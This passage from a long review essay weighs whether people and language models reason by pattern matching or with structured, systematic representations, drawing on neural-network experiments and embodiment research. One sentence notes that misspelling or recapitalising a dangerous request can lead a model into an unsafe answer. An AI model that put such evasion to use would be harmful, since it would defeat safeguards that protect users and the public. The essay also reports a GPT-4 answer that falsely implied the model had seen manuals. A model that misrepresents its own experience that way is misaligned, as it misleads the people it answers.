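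Studdiford and Lupyan explain the compass errors by saying that a painting makes people think of a room, where they seldom use north and south, while a city like Chicago makes them think of a map. This fits the finding that people did better on compass questions about distant places (61%) than about nearby things (50%). But the explanation also suggests that people should do better on nearby things when asked what is in front of Ali or behind him. Studdiford and Lupyan write in their discussion that people did, but their results show 68% for nearby things and 75% for distant ones. So people's answers clearly vary with content, but this explanation of why is doubtful.

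### Disabling parts of a model

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the errors inside the models, focusing on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. A head might respond to the relation in a question, such as "north of", or to its content, such as "painting".

To tell which, they made two kinds of variant of each question. Changing "north" to "south" changes the right answer, while changing "painting" to "mountain" leaves it alone. They then estimated what would happen if one head, while the model read the original question, behaved as it did for a variant. The measure was *D*, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one:

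effect of the swap = *D* before − *D* after

Suppose *D* is 4 for the painting question and falls to 1 when a single head is made to respond as it would to a question about a mountain. The effect is 4 − 1 = 3, so this head responds to content that should not matter. Averaging such effects over many questions gave each head one score for content and one for abstract relations. The heads whose content score most exceeded their abstraction score were classed as content-sensitive, and those at the other extreme as abstraction-sensitive.

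The activity of both kinds of head helped predict which questions people would get wrong, but the content-sensitive heads predicted this better. This remained true after controlling for how common the word sequences were and how probable they were according to GPT-2, an older model. Studdiford and Lupyan also disabled heads by setting their output to zero. Disabling the content-sensitive heads made the model resemble people much less. Disabling the abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than disabling randomly chosen heads did. Across 15 models, the correlation with human accuracy was about 0.14 lower with content-sensitive heads disabled than with abstraction-sensitive heads disabled.

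The models also became less accurate without their content-sensitive heads, so some of the lost resemblance to people may simply come from damage to the model. These heads tend to be in the early layers, where damage can disrupt all later processing, whereas the random heads used for comparison could come from any layer. But the better predictions support the same conclusion, and they did not require damaging the model. Content-sensitive processing therefore probably produces much of what is humanlike in these models' answers.

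### From models to people

The evidence for how the 142 people reasoned is indirect. The argument is that they make errors like the models' errors, which come from matching content, so the people's errors probably do too. But similar errors can have different causes. Language models learn from text written by people, who write far more about hot stew than about stew going cold near a lit stove. A model could pick up human expectations from such text without processing them as a brain does. Studdiford and Lupyan can also use the models to predict human errors in advance, which Margolis had no way to do. This is a real advance, but a model can predict someone's behaviour well without working like that person.

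The most accurate models are a further difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above people, but their answers resembled people's less than those of some weaker models did. Studdiford and Lupyan say they can't inspect these systems, so they can't rule out that the systems use abstract world models. They think a simpler explanation is that better training has taught the systems to form abstractions suited to the task. That may be right, but it is a conjecture. The evidence of content matching comes from models that share more of our mistakes, where one would expect to find it.

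Competence is an underlying ability, and performance is what someone does with it on a particular occasion. A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly hasn't lost the ability to add. Similarly, people may have a sound model of stoves and soup but fail to use it when answering dozens of odd questions online.

Studdiford and Lupyan answer that lapses of attention would be sporadic, while these errors recur in the same people and match those of the models. This is evidence against random lapses, but limits on time and memory can also produce regular errors. Someone who wants to save effort might treat "turns around" as a signal to reverse whatever direction came before, which always gives the right answer for "in front of" and the wrong one for "north of". Studdiford and Lupyan mention the rival view that people reason from a model of the world under limits of time, memory and computation,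 but their results don't exclude it. One of their findings fits it quite well. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, wrote more on the questions that people found harder. If those questions take more steps, we would expect people with little time to do worse on them.

A better test would give people plenty of time, a pencil and a reason to check their answers. If the difference between coffee and stew then disappeared, that would mean people have the general knowledge but often fail to apply it. If the difference persisted, it would be much harder to explain as a failure to apply what they know.

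People can also see these mistakes once they stop to think, as most can with the 7 in Wason's task after someone explains it. Studdiford and Lupyan accept this, and say their results don't imply that people can't represent abstract causal models. This is a substantial concession, because recognising the error takes a better process than the one that produced it. One could call that better process pattern matching only in the wide sense that excludes nothing, and then the coffee and stew examples would no longer be evidence that people reason by matching patterns.

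Their final argument is that matching suits the problems people usually face. In everyday life, causes are hard to separate and details often matter, so a reasoner who ignored the details would often go wrong. They think people manage more formal tasks largely with the help of taught procedures, diagrams and written working. The market children don't fit this account very well, because many of them found a general method for arithmetic during ordinary work, under time pressure, and used it in their heads.

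## The case that thought also needs rules and structured models

People who think the mind needs rules and structured models take our ability to rearrange the parts of a thought as their main evidence. For example, to know that a stove doesn't heat soup that is on the table, someone has to think of the stove, the soup and the relation "on" separately, so that they can imagine the soup in either place and work out what follows.

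### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned this ability into an argument against connectionism, the view that psychologists should describe the mind as a neural network. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Abilities to think are systematic. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John.
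2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it and not merely allow for it.
3. If thoughts consist of parts that can change places, the link follows. A mind that can combine "John", "loves" and "the girl" in one order can also combine them in the other.
4. Nothing about a neural network as such gives its states parts like these. One network might represent both thoughts and another only one of them.
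5. So the mind, at the level psychologists study, works on structured symbols and is not just a network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can behave systematically, and that the brain may be a network that runs a system of symbols, much as a computer's circuits run a program. But in that case, they argue, psychologists would be studying the program, and the network would only implement it.

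Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the second premise with a language of four sentences, which relate *a* and *b* to themselves and to each other. A list of all four could cover the language. But if every speaker turned out to have all four sentences, the list wouldn't explain why, since a list of three would work just as well for those three.

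The third premise is weaker than it looks. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one could design a symbolic system in which *a* can only come first, so it could represent "*a* sees *b*" but not "*b* sees *a*". They answer that symbolic systems are systematic by default, and that a designer would have to add a special restriction to prevent this. That seems right, but it makes the argument a comparison between two explanations, and a learning process that reliably made networks systematic could offer a competing explanation.

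Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the first premise was true of animals too. They were willing to bet that an animal that can learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger. In *Classicalism and Cognitive Architecture* (1994), Van Gelder and Niklasson complain that the 1988 paper cites no studies to show that cognition is systematic.

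### More systematic networks, less systematic people

One of the two usual replies from critics is that networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already made many attempts to build structured representations into networks. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several later models offered as answers to the challenge, but adds that it was generally unclear whether they succeeded.

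*Systematicity redux* sets out a dilemma for networks as theories of the mind. A network that doesn't explain systematicity is inadequate as such a theory, and one that explains it by implementing a system of symbols is no alternative to the symbolic theory. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants psychology to do without symbols, but much less of a problem for someone who only claims that a system can learn structured thought from examples.

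The other reply is that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. Van Gelder and Niklasson cite a 1983 study of scientists' reasoning. Some judged arguments like this one: if Rex is a terrier, he likes apples; Rex doesn't like apples; so Rex isn't a terrier. Others judged the same argument with the letters P and Q. The argument is valid in both versions, but 69% recognised this in the concrete version and only 41% in the abstract one. Even among those with some training in logic, the figures were 91% and 53%. If the scientists had simply applied a rule to the form of the argument, they should have done equally well on both versions.

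These figures are good evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn's other claim, that people draw inferences systematically, but not against the first premise as it applies to thoughts. A biologist who misjudges the abstract argument can presumably still understand both "if P then Q" and "if Q then P". Nobody in this dispute has identified a person who understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John".

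### Six marks of a language of thought

Fodor called the mind's supposed system of symbols a language of thought. Its "sentences" need not resemble English, but they have parts and a structure. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, list six properties by which researchers can recognise such a language:

| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate parts stand for a thing and for each of its features | One can drop "square" from "that is a pink square object" and keep the rest |
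| Role-filler independence | A role stays the same whoever fills it, and the filler stays the same in any role | John is the same John whether he loves Mary or she loves him |
| Predicate–argument structure | A thought applies a description to something, so it can be true or false | "Mary is tall" |
| Logical operators | There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" | "A or B" and "not A" together give "B" |
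| Inferential promiscuity | Thoughts enter into inferences automatically, without the help of a spoken language | Someone draws a conclusion before putting it into words |
| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for a category without any sensory detail | "Bottle", with no particular shape or colour |

A mental picture lacks the first property. The same patch of a picture shows both that something is pink and that it is square, so one can't delete the shape and keep the colour. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect the six properties to occur together, but they don't require a language of thought to have all of them. They claim only that language-like structure is an important part of thought, and they allow that the mind also uses pictures and maps, and perhaps systems like deep neural networks.

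A 2016 experiment by Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman supports their view. Adults learned categories of objects such as coloured circles and triangles, and a model that combined logical operators explained the pattern of learning well. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, accepts that adults can do well with such materials but doubts that logical operators underlie everyday thinking. People find it hard to learn a category like "red or a circle, but not both", though its logic is simple. They also learn simple rules better when they can easily name the features. Children under about five have great trouble with categories based on the simplest logical rules. The experiment therefore supports the view that adults use logical operators, but adults may have acquired these operators, perhaps with the help of language.

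Lupyan also disputes role-filler independence, the idea that a role stays the same whoever fills it. In an experiment he ran with Lilia Rissman, participants had to work out that they should sort events by who acted and who was acted upon. About 40% failed to do so in the time allowed, and those who succeeded did better with typical agents than with atypical ones. The effect of typicality is more troubling for Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, because it shouldn't matter how typical the agent is if roles are independent of their fillers. The failure rate is weaker evidence, because someone can see who is kicking whom and still not guess that the experimenter wants events sorted that way.

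In a 2023 commentary on the same paper, David Chalmers separated two claims that people often make together. The first is that thought uses structured representations, meaning that a thought has parts in definite roles. The second is that thinking is symbolic computation, meaning that its basic steps operate on whole symbols. Suppose a network stores "John loves the girl" as a thousand numbers. Someone who knows the code can recover who loves whom, but each step of the computation changes single numbers, none of which stands for John. This network has structured representations without symbolic computation. Chalmers objects only to the second claim, and he thinks Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend only the first. That seems fair, since their evidence is mostly about the form of thoughts, and they allow for many kinds of mechanism.

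### Teaching a network to be systematic

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni said in *Nature* that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by changing how a network is trained. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones.

Each task has its own invented language. Some words stand for coloured discs, and others are instructions for arranging discs. One task might look like this:

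| Words | Discs |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| fep | green |
| kiki | blue |
| dax blicket | red red red |
| fep blicket | green green green |
| kiki blicket | ? |

The answer is three blue discs, because "blicket" means "repeat three times". The network receives the question and all the examples as a single string. The words mean something else in the next task, so the network can't improve by memorising what "blicket" means, only by getting better at working out meanings from examples. After 100,000 tasks, training stops and the weights are fixed. Lake and Baroni then gave the network new languages, which it had to learn from the examples in the string. They reported that their best network was perfectly systematic. People could do the same test without the practice tasks.

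Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that network further, using a language with three instructions. "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red; "blue thrice" means three blues; and "after" puts what follows it first. "Red surround blue after blue thrice" should therefore give blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network could handle the same phrase with blue in place of red, but with red it gave the intended answer for only 46% of the possible pairings of words with colours. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the order of the examples, as Lake had suggested, the figure rose to 64%. If the answer from another possible grouping of the words also counts as correct, the two figures rise to 70% and 86%.

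The choice of colour also affected the network's accuracy, though it shouldn't have. In these tests, one colour word appeared in the examples only by itself, without an instruction. With the examples in their original order, the network got 62% right when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Goodale and Mascarenhas also generated 100 other strings in the same language. The network got 51 right for every pairing of words and colours, 24 for only some pairings and 25 for none.

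The network did worst just outside the range of its training instructions, which all produced between two and eight discs. It could learn "repeat five times", but not "repeat nine times" or "repeat once", which leaves the disc as it is. With instructions outside the range, it couldn't even copy an answer that was already among its examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks on instructions that included lengths three and five but not four, and these networks could not reliably handle length four.

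Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that the original test was less new to the network than it seemed. Of its 200 tasks, 179 used a combination of instructions that had already appeared in training under other names. On the worst of the tasks, the network was right only 41% of the time, partly because it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice".

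This network clearly learned something narrower than a rule. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit that nobody has tested people on the new strings, but it is hard to believe that an adult who understood "three times" and "five times" would be stumped by "four times". The results are weaker evidence about large language models, because this network was small and trained only on these puzzles. Lake and Baroni did report that GPT-4 scored 58% on their task, but that model came out in 2023.

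Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that even perfect answers would not have met the challenge, since Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of systematicity and not just systematic behaviour. They are right that a single successful network wouldn't provide that explanation. But Woydt and colleagues, who are equally critical of Lake and Baroni, grant that a learning method that reliably produced such abilities would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism. Such a method would give a reason why ordinary minds end up systematic, but Lake and Baroni's isn't reliable enough to do that.

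### Structure inside larger networks

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, take a more favourable view of networks in general. Lake is defending his own work, but the case doesn't depend on that work. Language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training text, such as a Shakespearean poem and a proof that there are infinitely many primes. Even with GPT-2, about 67% of the sentences it produced had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training text. Griffiths and colleagues accept that a gap remains between networks and people. For instance, misspelling a dangerous request or changing its capital letters can lead a model to give an unsafe answer.

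Griffiths and colleagues base their conclusion on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the steps it takes to solve it. Logic and grammar may describe the problem very well. It used to seem that only a system that manipulated symbols could solve it, so systematic behaviour was evidence of symbols in the head. Now that networks behave in much the same way, they argue, we can no longer infer from this behaviour which steps people take. They conclude that researchers need new evidence for mental symbols, not that people have none.

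They also point out that the successful networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, all products of symbolic systems. The networks also needed trillions of words, while a person learns a language from perhaps 10 million to 100 million. Networks trained on as much language as a child hears don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. So although a network can learn structure, we can't conclude that children learn it in the same way.

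Another approach is to look for the structure inside the network. If a network represented a sentence by adding up a list of numbers for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed giving each role a list of numbers as well, and multiplying each word's list by the list for its role before adding. In the simplest case, let the letters A, B and C be 1, 2 and 3, let first place be [1, 0], and let second place be [0, 1]. Then the pair CA is

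3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1]

while AC is [1, 3], so the order survives. The general formula is

*W*(Σ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*

where *fᵢ* is the list for a filler, such as "cats", and *rᵢ* the list for its role, such as subject. The sign ⊗ means that one multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and *W* and *b* stretch and shift the total.

Smolensky meant this as a way to design networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, asked whether ordinary networks arrive at it unaided. They fitted the formula to imitate a network's inner representations, replaced the originals with the imitations, and checked whether the network still gave the right output. They began with small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. With suitable roles, the output was entirely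 right at least 97% of the time, on average, for every type of network and every task. A version of the formula without positions did badly on these tasks, but it did well for networks trained to put the letters in alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter. So the networks had learned to represent order when their task required it.

McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in seven language models. They then studied one of these, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, more closely on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They report that its behaviour stayed largely the same when they replaced its representations of the problems with the formula's. When they changed the role of "clever" in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read that the doctor helped the clever lawyer. In something close to a direct test of role-filler independence,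 they also fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and found that it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject.

This evidence is limited because the researchers had to decide beforehand which roles to look for, and they used simple, made-up sentences. In the more complicated sentences, a word's position fitted the models' summaries of the sentence better than its grammatical role did. McCoy and colleagues also don't claim to explain how a network produces these representations, so in Chalmers's terms they have evidence of structured representation but not of symbolic computation.

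Quilty-Dunn and colleagues might not accept even that. They had already argued that multiplying fillers by roles destroys the identity of the original parts, so the product no longer contains a distinct representation of John, and role-filler independence is lost. McCoy and colleagues point out that a simple calculation can recover the representation of John, often with high accuracy. If the network can also recover it and use it in a new role, it is hard to see what a separate symbol would add.

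### Games without instructions

Griffiths and colleagues want tests that differ enough from the training data and treat people and machines alike. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is an attempt at such a test. It puts players in small, unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so they have to work out the controls and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out, the best model scored about 0.5%.

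In September 2026, the foundation gave two verified scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, each using a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view.

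Neither lookup nor simple association could plausibly produce scores like these. The model must be learning something about how each game works and using it to choose moves, which is roughly what a structured world model is for. But we can't tell from the scores what form this knowledge takes inside the model, and many narrower tricks could add up to a good score. The scores also don't show that the model can handle any new situation, because games made for one test tend to be alike, and developers can train on similar ones. The foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. The difference between the two harnesses also shows how much a model's reasoning can depend on help with memory, as people's reasoning can too.

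### Pencil and paper

This dependence fits the defence of pattern matching by Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, who argue that people manage strict logic and mathematics by recognising patterns in notation, diagrams and language. Someone doing long division, for example, only has to see what to do with the next few digits and never has to grasp the whole problem.

Some evidence suggests that such tools change how people think. Lupyan mentions that children who can read can count the words in a spoken sentence, while children who can't read struggle to. We wouldn't expect reading to matter if speech came to the mind already divided into word-like symbols. He also mentions that having names for things affects how people learn rules, which suggests that spoken language helps too.

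Fodor and Pylyshyn interpret the pencil differently. People understand long sentences better when they have more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper. The natural explanation is that these help their memory and attention, and that they already knew the language. On this view, a pencil helps with long division the way a larger desk helps with a jigsaw puzzle.

Both sides are probably right about different cases. Few people would discover long division by themselves, so the notation and the teaching evidently supply more than memory. But notation can't supply everything, because someone has to use it. A person adding figures must treat a 7 in the tens column the same way whether it counts sheep or dollars, and must not confuse it with a 7 in the units column. Recognising the 7 is pattern matching in quite a narrow sense. Keeping the digit separate from its place, and both from what they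 count, requires the role-filler independence that the defence was supposed to make unnecessary. The market children in Kolkata and Delhi, who split up numbers in their heads, could do something like this without paper.

The defence also tends to confuse how people learn an ability with what the ability is. Even if children must hear and see "if" and "not" to learn to use them strictly, an adult who has learned this can follow a short argument in their head, without hearing or seeing the words. Similarly, language models may need text produced by symbol users to acquire structured representations, but they can then use those representations on sentences nobody has written before.

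So "thought is pattern matching" is defensible mainly as a claim about learning and habit. People learn from cases, and how closely a new problem resembles old ones strongly affects which method they try and whether they apply it correctly. But some of what they learn has parts that they can rearrange and apply to things they have never met. An account of thought that leaves this out can't explain why anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". We don't yet know whether the brain does this with symbols or with something more like Smolensky's sums. Either way, calling people or language models pattern matchers in this sense doesn't imply that they can't follow rules.

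## How acting with a body shapes what is learned

People need examples to learn patterns from, and according to the second of the five premises, they get these examples by handling things in the world. Defenders of this idea often treat three separate claims as one.

The learning thesis is that the body supplies the experience people learn from. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), described typists who can find every letter with their fingers but can't say where the letters are. They learned the keyboard by using it. Hubert Dreyfus took much of his case against symbolic AI from Merleau-Ponty. It would count against the learning thesis if someone had an ability but had never had the bodily experience that supposedly teaches it.

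The storage thesis holds that people store concepts partly in the brain's systems for sensing and moving, as the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1999. On this view, thinking of a chair partly means re-running the experience of seeing one and sitting on it, which psychologists call simulation. The idea has a long history. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that Aristotle thought it impossible to think without mental images. If the storage thesis is right, people who lack a sense or limb should lack the concepts that depend on it, or at least have poorer versions of them.

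The activity thesis, that sensing and moving are themselves part of thinking, is more radical. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued for it in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). A simple example is a child who uses her fingers to keep track of the number she has reached while counting. To refute the thesis, a researcher would have to stop the bodily activity and find that the thinking went on as before. But a living person's eyes still move and heart still beats, and a defender can always say that this was the activity that mattered. The thesis is therefore testable only if its defenders say beforehand which activity a given thought needs.

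A person can accept one of these claims without the others. For example, people might need hands to learn what "grasp" means, but then store the meaning in a part of the brain that has nothing to do with hands.

### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether an animal can learn to use its eyes just by looking. They raised kittens in the dark and, for a few hours a day, put them in pairs in a lit drum with striped walls. A bar that turned on a central post joined each pair. One kitten walked around in a harness at one end of the bar, and its movements carried the other kitten, which sat in a basket at the opposite end. Both saw much the same stripes go by, but only the walking kitten controlled the movement.

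The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, to blink at approaching objects and to avoid the deep side of a drop covered with glass. The carried kittens did not. Their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving things, but they hadn't learned how to respond to what they saw. After two days of running around in a lit room, they passed the tests too.

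The experiment supports the learning thesis for one kind of ability, steering by sight, which obviously involves the body. Some skills of this kind also seem to build on others. Hein later reported that kittens can't learn to reach for things by sight until they have learned to walk by sight.

Similar evidence from people shows that early practice matters for skilled movement and is hard to replace. *Early life experience sets hard limits on motor learning* compares adults born with a partial arm, who had used an artificial one since they were toddlers, with people who had lost an arm as adults. The lifelong users reached for targets less accurately with the artificial arm. The people who had lost an arm did about as well as a control group, presumably because they had grown up reaching with a natural one. Among those born with a partial arm, the ones who got an artificial arm earliest controlled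 it best.

This shows that kittens need to move to learn to steer by sight. None of it is evidence for the activity thesis, because it doesn't show that their movements are part of seeing once they have learned.

### Counting bytes

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, uses arithmetic to argue that text is too thin a source to learn about the world from. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces an early version of the argument. A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes each, which makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each of the child's two optic nerves has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, the child has taken in

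16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

or more than 50 times as much as the model.

In the newer version in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the child's lead has gone. LeCun now puts all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes and says the child has seen roughly the same amount. For that to be right, each fibre must carry about 1 byte a second instead of 10. Other estimates of what the optic nerves carry are lower still, at between 1 and 10 megabits a second. The result depends almost entirely on which rate one chooses:

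| Assumed flow to the brain | Total by age four | Compared with a model's 2 × 10¹³ bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes per fibre per second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 58 times as much |
| 1 byte per fibre per second | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 6 times as much |
| 10 megabits per second in all | 7.2 × 10¹³ bytes | 3.6 times as much |
| 1 megabit per second in all | 7.2 × 10¹² bytes | about a third as much |

Measured in words, however, a model's training data is far larger than a child's, with trillions against millions. Yet Frank (2023) points out that even a child in a home with little talk, who hears about 6 million words by the age of five, can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Children must therefore have some advantage other than the amount of language they get. It could be what they see and touch, as LeCun thinks, but it could also be talking with people who answer them, or evolved abilities.

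The number of bytes is a poor measure of how much can be learned from them. By this calculation, an hour facing a blank wall delivers about as many bytes as an hour in a market. LeCun knows that video is highly redundant and considers this an advantage, because a system can learn by predicting one part of a scene from another. That may be right, but then learning depends on how the parts of the data are related rather than on how much data there is. The calculation also leaves out whether the learner is acting. Held and Hein's two kittens received about the same number of bytes but learned different things, and a system that only watched video would be in the position of the kitten in the basket.

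By this measure, children who are blind from birth receive no data, but they learn to talk and reason like other children.

### Colour without sight

John Locke thought a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow and still believe that "yellow" meant a texture. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested how much people born blind know about how things look.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 people born blind, and a similar group of sighted people, cards with the names of 30 animals. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour, and then described each pile. The researchers compared how the two groups had sorted the animals. They also scored how easily sighted people could describe their piles, with a higher score when people used few words and chose the same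 ones:

| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The blind participants did worst with colour, although it is the easiest part of an animal's appearance to describe. This suggests that they did not learn about appearance by remembering what sighted people told them. Kim and colleagues think they mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Their answers fit this explanation. Half said that hippos have fur, as most mammals do. Asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear had the most different shape, 63% chose the gorilla, while 70% of sighted people chose the wolf. More than half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish. Most sighted people said skin, because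 a shark's scales are too fine to see easily.

Kim and colleagues can't rule out an explanation, going back to Locke, that blind people know shapes through touch and so can use descriptions of them. The results for shape therefore show only that people can do without sight, not that they can do without sensory experience altogether. Colour is a better test because only sight detects it.

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, therefore asked people what colour a thing is, why it is that colour, and how likely two things of the same kind are to match. Blind people often got the colour wrong, and only about half said that bananas are yellow. But their answers to the other questions were much like those of sighted people. For example, they thought two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars. According to Indiana Public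 Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), someone who believed that polar bears are black explained that this would help the bears absorb heat. This person was wrong about the colour but understood that colour affects warmth and that an animal's colour may have a use.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked people how many colours various objects are likely to have. People born blind said that fairy tale books would have more colours than instruction manuals, and fruit sweets more than painkillers. One explained that colours grab a child's attention. On average, a blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, and a sighted person's at 0.72. The researchers also put the questions to a version of GPT-4 trained only on text, and its answers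 correlated at about 0.5 with people's. Its answer about the manual was sensible, but it began "Most I've seen", which falsely implied that the model had seen manuals.

So people can reason well about colour without ever having seen it, but sight still seems to affect how readily they use colour, as well as which colours they know. Kim, Elli and Bedny mention an earlier study in which blind people took less account of colour when judging how similar things were, even if they knew the colours. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age share the common feeling that red is heavier than yellow, but feel it less strongly. None of these tasks measures whether someone knows what red looks like.

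These findings are also a problem for the storage thesis. People who have never seen can't be reasoning about colour by re-running visual experiences. Barsalou could reply that sighted people still do so, and that blind people have a different concept that serves many of the same purposes. That reply is consistent, but he would have to give up the idea that reasoning about colour requires the visual concept.

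### Handing over a pen

For many years, the best-known evidence for the storage thesis was an experiment Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak published in 2002. Participants judged whether sentences made sense, and answered "yes" by moving a hand either towards their body or away from it. Some sentences described a movement towards them ("Art handed you the pen") and others a movement away ("You handed Art the pen"). Responses took about 1.8 seconds, and were 155 milliseconds faster when the two directions matched. The natural explanation was that people understand the sentence partly by simulating the movement, which helps them move in the same direction and hinders them from moving in the opposite one.

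That experiment had 35 participants. In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) repeated a later version of it in 18 laboratories, with 1,278 participants left after exclusions. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part. The team agreed in advance that an effect under 50 milliseconds would be too small to matter. In the laboratories that tested native English speakers, people took this long, in milliseconds, to start moving:

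| | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement towards the body | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The average is 1,935 both when the directions match ((1,928 + 1,942) ÷ 2) and when they don't ((1,929 + 1,941) ÷ 2). None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper by researchers on embodied language, offers the defence that the average may hide two real effects. In almost every laboratory, the results formed two clusters, with a matching direction speeding some people up and slowing others down. The paper suggests that the complicated procedure could be responsible, since people heard the sentences instead of reading them and the direction of the response could change on every trial. This is worth testing, but the original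 theory predicted that matching would help. If matching can also hinder, researchers need to specify in advance when they expect each effect.

Even a reliable effect would have been weak evidence that people simulate what a whole sentence describes. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that many of the sentences end in words like "to you", which might call up a movement by themselves just before the person responds.

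Morey and colleagues accept that their result weakens the published case for embodiment, but say it has no clear implications for other kinds of evidence, such as brain scans that show activity in movement areas while people read about actions. However, that activity might come after understanding and contribute nothing to it, just as the word "lemon" can make someone's mouth water only after they have understood it.

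### Hands one never had

A better test is whether people can understand movements they have never been able to make. In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) studied people born with missing or severely shortened arms. According to one influential theory, we understand other people's hand movements by silently imitating them, so these people should have had trouble. But across eight experiments, with some variation between individuals, they perceived, predicted and remembered hand and arm actions as efficiently as other people.

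Most people see a moving arm as slightly ahead of where it really is, except when that position would be awkward for a real arm. The participants in these experiments had the same illusion, even though they had no such arms to imitate the movement with. They must have learned what arms can comfortably do by watching other people. Researchers had previously taken the illusion as a sign that viewers were imitating the movement.

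Vannuscorps and Caramazza later partly changed their minds. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) reports on eight people born without typical arms and 27 others. The two groups did equally well with ordinary films of someone miming an action, such as playing the guitar. When the films showed only moving dots, one for each main joint, the people born without typical arms were less accurate with arm actions than with leg actions, compared with the others. Imitation may therefore help when an action is hard to see, much as lip-reading helps in a noisy room. Eight people is a small group, but this is the best evidence here for the storage thesis, and on this evidence the body's contribution is helpful but not necessary.

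People born without a limb may compensate by becoming unusually good at watching. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* raises this possibility about people born with facial paralysis, some of whom recognise expressions as well as anyone. If so, other people might still normally rely on imitation, even though it isn't necessary.

*The Impact of Limited Previous Motor Experience on Action Possibility Judgments* studied people with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, often from early childhood. Asked how long various movements would take, they gave longer times for harder movements, just as other people do. The paper attributes this to mentally simulating the movements. But if simulation explains the pattern both in people who have moved all their lives and in people who have moved very little, the pattern is not evidence that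 simulation requires having moved, or that anyone is simulating at all.

### What kind of interaction is necessary

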